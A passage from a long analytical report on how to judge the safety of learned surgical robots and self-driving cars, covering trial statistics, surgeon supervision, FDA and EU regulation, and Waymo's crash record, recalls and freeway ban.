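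The upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag properly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a 5% error rate would mean about one wrong flag a minute. The robot still succeeded because most of its mistakes could be undone. If it moves the arm the wrong way, it can reassess three seconds later, but it cannot undo a cut once the scissors have closed.

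The experiment left out much of what makes surgery dangerous, since the tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing. SRT-H still performed well when the researchers added red dye to simulate blood, which it had never seen, but dye on a still surface is much easier to cope with than a bleeding artery. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers altered the tools for that test so that neither cut anything.

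### What eight successes in eight rule out

With so few trials the 3/n rule is too rough. The exact bound on the failure rate $p$ is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31.$$

At one-sided 95% confidence, SRT-H could therefore fail on up to about 31% of similar gallbladders. Its true failure rate may be much lower, but eight trials are too few to show that.

Counting steps makes the record look longer without making it stronger. Eight procedures of 17 steps give 136 successes, and if the steps were independent, the bound would be about 2.2% per step. Over a procedure of 17 steps, however, that comes to

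$$1-(1-0.022)^{17}\approx 0.31,$$

which is the same bound as before.

For comparison, published estimates suggest that surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show with 95% confidence that a robot does no worse, its developers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury, under conditions close to those in patients. The comparison isn't exact, since many of SRT-H's failures would be harmless, such as having to place a clip again. But a procedure can count as a success and still injure the patient, if the robot damages something the list of steps doesn't mention.

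### VLA models on other surgical tasks

General-purpose VLA models do much worse than SRT-H, though on different tasks. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) trained four of these models on more than 800 simulated demonstrations and tested each one 50 times on each of eight tasks.

| Task | Best success rate | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up gauze | 78% | π0.5 |
| Pick up a needle | 8% | π0.5 and SmolVLA |
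| Touch tissue with a cauterising tool | 76% | OpenVLA |
| Pick gauze from among similar objects | 36% | π0.5 |
| Pick a needle from among similar objects | 10% | π0.5 |
| Clip the named part of a vessel | 72% | OpenVLA |
| Move an object to a given place | 56% | π0 |
| Pick up gauze and place it on a bleeding site | 2% | π0 |

No model did well on every task. OpenVLA could find a vessel but often failed to close its gripper on gauze, while π0.5 could pick up gauze but clipped the right part of the vessel only 14% of the time. Some of this reflects the training, since SmolVLA never managed to pick up gauze after learning several tasks together but succeeded 82% of the time after learning only that task. Sun and colleagues consider the camera's narrow and often blocked view the most serious obstacle, and a better model would not remove it.

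The benchmark measures competence and provides little information about injury. It scores a missed clip the same whether the clip lands on nothing or on the wrong vessel. The simulator also does not compute contact forces. It attaches an object to the gripper once their positions and movements meet certain conditions, so a grasp that would crush tissue could count as a success.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, using two real robot arms to handle needles and cut pieces from soft artificial tissue. They were worried about action chunks, which are sequences of movements planned in advance, because a robot that continues a planned cut after the tissue has slipped will cut in the wrong place.

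Their method makes π0.5 generate each chunk twice, from nearly identical random noise, and measures how far the two versions differ at each step $i$:

$$\delta_i=\lVert A_i^{(1)}-A_i^{(2)}\rVert.$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold, or jumps from one step to the next, the robot executes only the steps before that point and then looks again. Out of a maximum of 25 steps at a time, it executed an average of about 24 while lifting tissue and 17 while cutting it.

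With 20 trials per condition, end-to-end successes rose from 11 to 12 (55% to 60%) with needles and from 11 to 16 (55% to 80%) with tissue. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one with tissue would still arise by chance about 18% of the time. In a smaller comparison with ten runs each, cutting succeeded 40% of the time with the longest chunks, 60% with the best fixed chunk length and 70% with the adaptive method, so much of the gain may come from looking more often.

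Like several of the failure detectors described earlier, the method detects uncertainty. If the model confidently chooses the wrong duct, it would produce two nearly identical plans and the robot would continue. The tissue can also slip after the robot has begun a chunk of actions, and the robot won't detect the slip until the next image.

Automating a surgical camera is safer than automating scissors because the surgeon can see when the view is poor and wait, although a poor view can still lead the surgeon to cut the wrong thing. In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model chooses only the direction of the camera's movement. A conventional controller sets the distance, keeps the pivot in place and enforces safety limits, and the surgeon can override it. On artificial and pig tissue,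 the system kept the view 35% better centred than junior surgeons did and reduced shaking by 62%. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports live trials in which a system managed the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations.

### What a supervising surgeon can catch

The usual safeguard proposed against all these failures is a supervising surgeon. How much this helps depends on whether the surgeon has to react to a movement or can approve it beforehand.

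Few studies have timed surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot, so the best evidence comes from drivers. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second covers 27 mm in that time. If an artery is 5 mm from the blade, the surgeon has half a second. A surgeon whose hands are already on the controls might react in less than a second, but would still be too late.

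Attention also fades over time. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 25% after that. Surgeons should do better, because they are experts with a patient in front of them and an operation is more absorbing than a clock hand, but a robot that rarely makes mistakes gives even an expert little to react to.

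It works better for the surgeon to review and approve what the robot proposes before it acts. Lee and colleagues found that cleared robots at levels 2 and 3 control risk this way. A learned robot could pause before each clip and cut, mark the chosen structure on the screen and wait for approval. SRT-H already pauses for new clips, so the extra time might be modest. The surgeon could take as long as necessary, so reaction time would no longer matter for the choice of target. Approval doesn't cover movements between the approved steps, when an arm can still tear tissue.

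Approval can also become a reflex. Suppose the robot's failure rate really were 31% and every failure would cause an injury unless the surgeon stopped it. To bring the injury rate down to 3 in 1,000, the surgeon would have to catch

$$1-\frac{0.003}{0.31}\approx 99\%$$

of the failures. Developers could measure this on artificial tissue by having the robot propose wrong cuts at unpredictable moments. Showing that surgeons catch at least 99% would take about 300 wrong proposals without a single miss. The tests would have to include smoke and blood, since a surgeon who sees only what the robot sees may make the same mistake.

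*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes systems that share control with the surgeon according to how confident the software is. This directs the surgeon's attention to the difficult moments, but it gives no warning when the software is confident and wrong. The surgeon also needs time to understand the situation before taking over, and the robot may hand over control just as bleeding starts.

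Supervising surgeons also have to keep their own operating skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but a surgeon who has spent years approving a robot's cuts may also find it harder to finish an operation by hand. In the humanoid trials, the team decided in advance when they would abandon the robot, for instance if they could no longer see well enough to continue. Such a rule protects patients only if someone in the room can still do the operation without the robot.

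### What regulators require

The FDA has treated surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Of the 49 robots in the study by Lee and colleagues, 44 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five had no suitable predecessor and used the De Novo route, which can make a new device the reference for later ones. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying data from clinical tests.

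Small differences between each device and the one before it can add up, so a manufacturer might one day claim that a robot that cuts on its own is equivalent to one that merely holds a tool steady. Lee and colleagues report speculation that the FDA would place robots at autonomy levels 4 and 5 in its high-risk class, which requires premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review.

In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft on what it expects in applications for surgical robots. The draft's subjects include delay, control of instrument position, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It doesn't cover autonomous robots or those that a surgeon operates from outside the room, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, although the FDA says parts of it may be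 relevant to them. The agency scheduled a workshop on both kinds for 2 and 3 December 2026. Another US health agency, ARPA-H, is providing up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

Updates are a separate problem because retraining a VLA model can change every movement it makes. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. A plan might cover retraining a network on images from a new camera. But the device has to keep its intended use, so a plan should not turn a camera assistant into a robot that cuts.

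Everything depends on the tests in the plan. If a plan allowed any new version that completed eight gallbladders without a failure, a version that failed 20% of the time would pass with a probability of

$$0.8^8\approx 0.17,$$

or one time in six.

IEC 80601-2-77, the international standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, sets requirements for basic safety and "essential performance". Essential performance is a clinical function whose loss or degradation, beyond limits the manufacturer specifies, would create an unacceptable risk. Choosing the right duct would surely qualify for an autonomous robot, but the standard gives no accepted error rate for a network that makes that choice.

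In the European Union, surgical robots need certification under the Medical Device Regulation. Gumbs and colleagues criticise the regulation because it treats a device as fixed once it is certified. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. It also lets providers specify planned changes in advance. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. From the later date, manufacturers of these products will have to design the AI so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

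## Driving: whether a good crash record establishes safety

SRT-H's eight operations are far too few to estimate an injury rate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and by its own analysis its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports this record alongside the decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 11 November to bar the same cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

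Both judgments can be sound, because the crash record covers collisions on city streets, while the DMV acted mainly because cars had driven into freeway construction zones without hitting anyone.

### One model or two

In a car, a VLA model usually outputs a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds, and conventional software turns it into steering and braking. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs. In an end-to-end design, a single network computes the trajectory from camera images and any instruction. In a dual-system design, a slow vision-language model interprets the scene and advises a fast planner, which computes the trajectory and can enforce physical and safety limits.

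Companies mix the two approaches. Waymo's research model EMMA generates a trajectory directly from camera images, but the company's cars use a system with several parts, which Waymo described in December 2025. One network rapidly combines camera, laser and radar data, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Another network uses both outputs to generate a trajectory, and a separate onboard layer checks it. Waymo didn't say in that description how often the vision-language model changes what the car does.

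NVIDIA's Alpamayo is an end-to-end VLA model that writes a short explanation along with its trajectory. When NVIDIA released it in January 2026, it presented Alpamayo as a teacher that developers could use to train smaller models, rather than a model to run directly in the car. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional safety stack, and a driver has to supervise both.

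The British company Wayve tested LINGO-2, a single model that drives and comments on its driving, on public roads in 2024. Nissan plans to combine Wayve's commercial software with its own laser-based perception in a driver-assistance system from 2027. In China, Li Auto's cars ran a fast network alongside a slower vision-language model in 2024, and the company began replacing the pair with one VLA model in 2025. That year, XPeng announced a VLA model that skips the step of putting the scene into words. Li Auto and XPeng both sell these systems as driver assistance, with conventional emergency braking and a human driver as safeguards. None of these companies has described a car that carries passengers unsupervised on a VLA model alone.

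### Hazards on the road

A car needs new steering and braking commands every 20 to 100 milliseconds, but one answer from a vision-language model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds on typical onboard hardware, according to Guo and Su (2026), in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*. At 65 mph, or 29 m/s, a car travels

$$29\ \text{m/s}\times 2\ \text{s}=58\ \text{m}$$

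before the slowest answer arrives. By then it may have passed the first cones of a lane closure.

Developers therefore try to use language less. DualDriveVLA, one of the systems that Guo and Su review, runs its language model in only about 15% of scenarios. It scores 91.0 on a planning benchmark, compared with 92.1 for a version that always runs both parts of the system and picks the better result. But if the network that selects those scenarios classifies a coned-off lane as routine, the language model won't be used to interpret it. Another system, Orion-Lite, uses language only in training. Its vision-only network, with 0.1 billion parameters, learned from a model with 7 billion and outperformed it on a simulated driving benchmark. Driving without the language model removes the delay, but it also removes any written reasoning that an engineer could check.

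Cars can also miss real objects, or brake for ones that aren't there and risk being hit from behind. They can also detect an object but wrongly predict how it will move. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports that two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted its path.

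A car can recognise a signal to stop and still move off too soon. On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the software did not keep following the officer's command once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had already reported a similar error to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Testing whether the software recognises signals in single images would not have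 revealed either error.

Passengers who can instruct a car in words might ask for something unsafe, and the models in Language2Drive did not reliably follow even safe requests. A Waymo passenger can choose a destination and ask the car to pull over, but can't tell it to overtake a bus, so Waymo's crash record contains almost no evidence about this hazard.

A self-driving car in difficulty usually stops, but whether that is safe depends on where it stops. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways but was sent onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge by a routing error in October 2025. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past it, but after more than two minutes an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.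 Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Pulling over can be dangerous too. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

### Help from remote staff

When a Waymo can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker and use the answer as one input while its software continues to drive. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such a system is "highly automated" but not autonomous. Safety assurance depends less on that label than on what happens when the worker's answer is late or wrong.

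A fallback that works for one car can fail when the same event affects hundreds. In late December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Waymo explained that its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops, but that many requested confirmation at the same time and the requests piled up. As a result, cars stood still in the streets.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin prompted a remote worker to say whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car illegally passed the bus. A surgeon supervising a robot has the same task when approving its next cut, and that approval is supposed to prevent this kind of error.

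### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo bases its comparison on 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

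The benchmark starts from police reports and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits somebody has also crashed once in 100 miles, so comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

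The analysts then correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32%. To do this they divide the reported rate by 0.68. Critics could object that the true share may differ between cities. But if every injury crash had been reported, the benchmark would still be

$$3.77\times 0.68\approx 2.56$$

per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower. The airbag figures include no such correction and show the same 82% reduction. They also answer another objection, that robotaxis often drive empty and so have fewer people to injure, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

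Location matters more, since the human-driver injury rate is 6.71 in the San Francisco area and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's analysts therefore weight the benchmark by where the company's cars drive, including within each city. They can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only about three crashes, judging from Waymo's figures, where the human rate would have produced about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, at 95% confidence. Waymo also relies on the police report alone to classify a crash as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

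Even 271 million miles are too few to draw a conclusion about deaths, and Waymo agrees. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, Waymo would need about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one, to show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than American drivers. This is a rough guide, since the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo's record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the comparison counts deaths regardless of fault.

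Counting crashes regardless of fault probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious.

Another of Waymo's rules could instead make its cars look safer than they are. The comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo, so it would leave out the pickup that fell from US 101. Police data don't count an untouched human driver either, so the rule is consistent, but the comparison misses harm caused without contact on both sides. If robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do, the comparison won't show the resulting harm to others when nothing touches the robotaxi.

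### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the IIHS researchers kept only the 22% that people would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure strongly supports Waymo's own figure of 82%, because the researchers chose the crashes themselves, although the mileage came from Waymo.

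The results varied by city. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Slow streets also produce fewer injuries whoever is driving, and Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes.

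The human average is also an easy benchmark to beat, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while covering almost none of the miles, the remaining drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Other critics note that the average human-driven car is old and lacks automatic braking. But in a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so newer cars account for little of the gap.

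Reimer's criticism is harder to answer. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles describe a system that no longer exists. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the latest update added 50 million miles. Suppose the cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the first 221 million, and a bad update then doubled the rate. The combined rate would be

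$$\frac{221\times 0.6+50\times 1.2}{271}\approx 0.71,$$

which is still 81% below the benchmark. Waymo pools its versions because smaller samples give less certain results, but the headline figure therefore reacts slowly to a decline. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher behind UL 4600, objects that such totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.

### What Tesla and others disclose

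The IIHS researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage.

Tesla said in November 2025 that owners using its supervised driving software travel about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. A person has to watch the road and take over when this software makes a mistake, so every crash that the person prevents improves the figure. The figure therefore can't show how safely the software would drive alone. Tesla's robotaxis would provide better evidence, but the company marked its descriptions of the crashes as confidential in its 2025 reports to NHTSA.

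BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions a federal investigation of Tesla's driving software that began with 58 incident reports. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). These investigations are not findings, so they don't show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous than Waymo's. Tesla hasn't released the numbers outsiders would need to compare the two.

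### Freeway closures and the November recalls

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. At the launch, its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, warned that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction and police activity soon caused problems.

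NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated all 3,871 affected cars by the end of June, and brought back passenger rides from late July.

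Between 1 October and 6 November, cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Officers had to block its path with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November. California's ban followed two days later, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

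On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Such a recall is a legal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy is usually an over-the-air software update.

| Recall | What the cars did | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Drove on before a school bus had turned off its lights | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim remedy on all affected cars |
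| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Better recognition of zones, higher priority for avoiding them, lower speed if inside one |
| November 2026, closed lanes | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips; permanent fix still in development |
| November 2026, hand signals | Drove on after losing sight of an officer | Software update, completed on 6 November |

At least two of the earlier fixes didn't fully work. The construction-zone errors came back within months. Austin's school district counted at least five illegal passes of school buses after an update meant to stop them, BGR reports. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The ban on freeway trips is the most dependable remedy in the table because the car only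 has to know which road it is on, and the software doesn't have to recognise anything unusual.

### How a low average can hide a repeated error

A car's overall injury rate adds up the contributions of all the situations it meets:

$$R=\sum_s f_s\,e_s\,h_s.$$

Here $f_s$ is how often situation $s$ occurs per mile, $e_s$ is the chance that the car makes an error in it, and $h_s$ is the chance that the error injures someone. A large $e_s$ hardly affects the total if $f_s$ is small.

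Suppose a car meets a lane closure once in 100,000 miles, enters one closure in ten, and seriously injures a worker in one entry out of 100. The contribution is

$$10^{-5}\times 0.1\times 0.01=10^{-8}\ \text{per mile},$$

or 0.01 per million miles. Added to Waymo's rate of 0.67 for all injury crashes, this would be invisible. It would, however, nearly double the company's rate of serious crashes, and the road workers would face a car that ignores one closure in ten. These numbers are invented, because the incident counts don't include the closures that the cars handled correctly. In Waymo's published comparison the contribution would be exactly zero, since that comparison leaves out freeways.

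Shared software makes the problem worse because every car in a fleet can make the same mistake. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually doesn't, but seven Waymos made the same kind of mistake on one day in May. Standard confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, and that assumption can fail badly for a fleet in situations its software misunderstands. But shared software also means that one good update corrects every car at once.

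Regulators can test such an update without waiting for the average to change. If Waymo staged 300 varied closures and its cars entered none of them, the company could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than 1% of similar closures. The testing takes days on a test track, but the staged closures have to resemble real ones, including half-finished rows of cones and police cars parked across a lane.

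### Hazards without a fault

No part of these cars had broken. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases in road vehicles. It attributes them to a triggering condition that exposes a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. In the May collision, the insufficiency was that the car did not retain the officer's command, and the triggering condition was traffic that hid the officer.

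The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that few remain. They can improve the software or narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Waymo narrowed its domain when it stopped driving on freeways.

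ISO 21448 sets no general limit on how many unknown hazards may remain. Its method also depends on engineers being able to describe triggering conditions, which is hard to do when a VLA model reacts to details nobody thought to list. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document from 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles.

### Crash reporting and permission to drive

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. It relies on a 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Even light contact could count as a crash, so the totals look alarming. Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

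NHTSA's crash-reporting order can lead to quick action. The agency opened its investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) based on a single crash report. But the order doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage, and a car that blocks an ambulance or enters a closed lane without hitting anything need not appear in the crash data. An amendment in June 2025 also dropped some minor incidents from the reporting rules, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may not mean safer driving. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

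States decide who may operate self-driving cars. California requires separate permits for testing and commercial service. Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The freeway ban is one such restriction, imposed in response to near misses despite Waymo's low injury rate on city streets.

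Other countries ask for more evidence in advance. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside North America apply, has set approval requirements since 2021 for cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations for a vote in June. The draft is based on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in use. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In December 2025 China approved its first two car models for limited driving without constant supervision on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

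Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's because it excludes drunk and careless drivers. It is also harder to measure, since nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive.

Waymo bases each decision to release software on a safety case. It uses its crash record afterwards to check whether that process works, and doesn't offer the record as proof that its cars are safe enough.

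### What Waymo's miles reveal about VLA models

Waymo's record is good evidence that a driver built from opaque neural networks can be safe on public roads. But that record results from a combination of networks, laser and radar sensors, trajectory checks, remote staff and a restricted choice of roads, and nobody outside the company can say how much the vision-language model contributes. Waymo could measure this by replaying recorded drives in simulation with that model switched off, and could publish how often the trajectory improved or worsened.

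The April incidents involving closed lanes are discouraging because developers add vision-language models to handle tasks like interpreting unusual arrangements of cones and signs, and Waymo had described such a model in its system months earlier. The model's output may have been wrong or too late, or the system may never have used the model, and each of these failures would need a different fix.

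A carmaker that wants to sell a VLA model using only cameras can't use Waymo's miles as evidence and has to collect its own. To show at 95% confidence that the model does no worse than Waymo's human benchmark, the carmaker would need, by the $3/n$ rule, about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or about 14 million without a serious one. A good model could pass the first test within weeks with a fleet of a few hundred cars. For deaths it would again need about 275 million miles, all on software similar enough for the results to be pooled.
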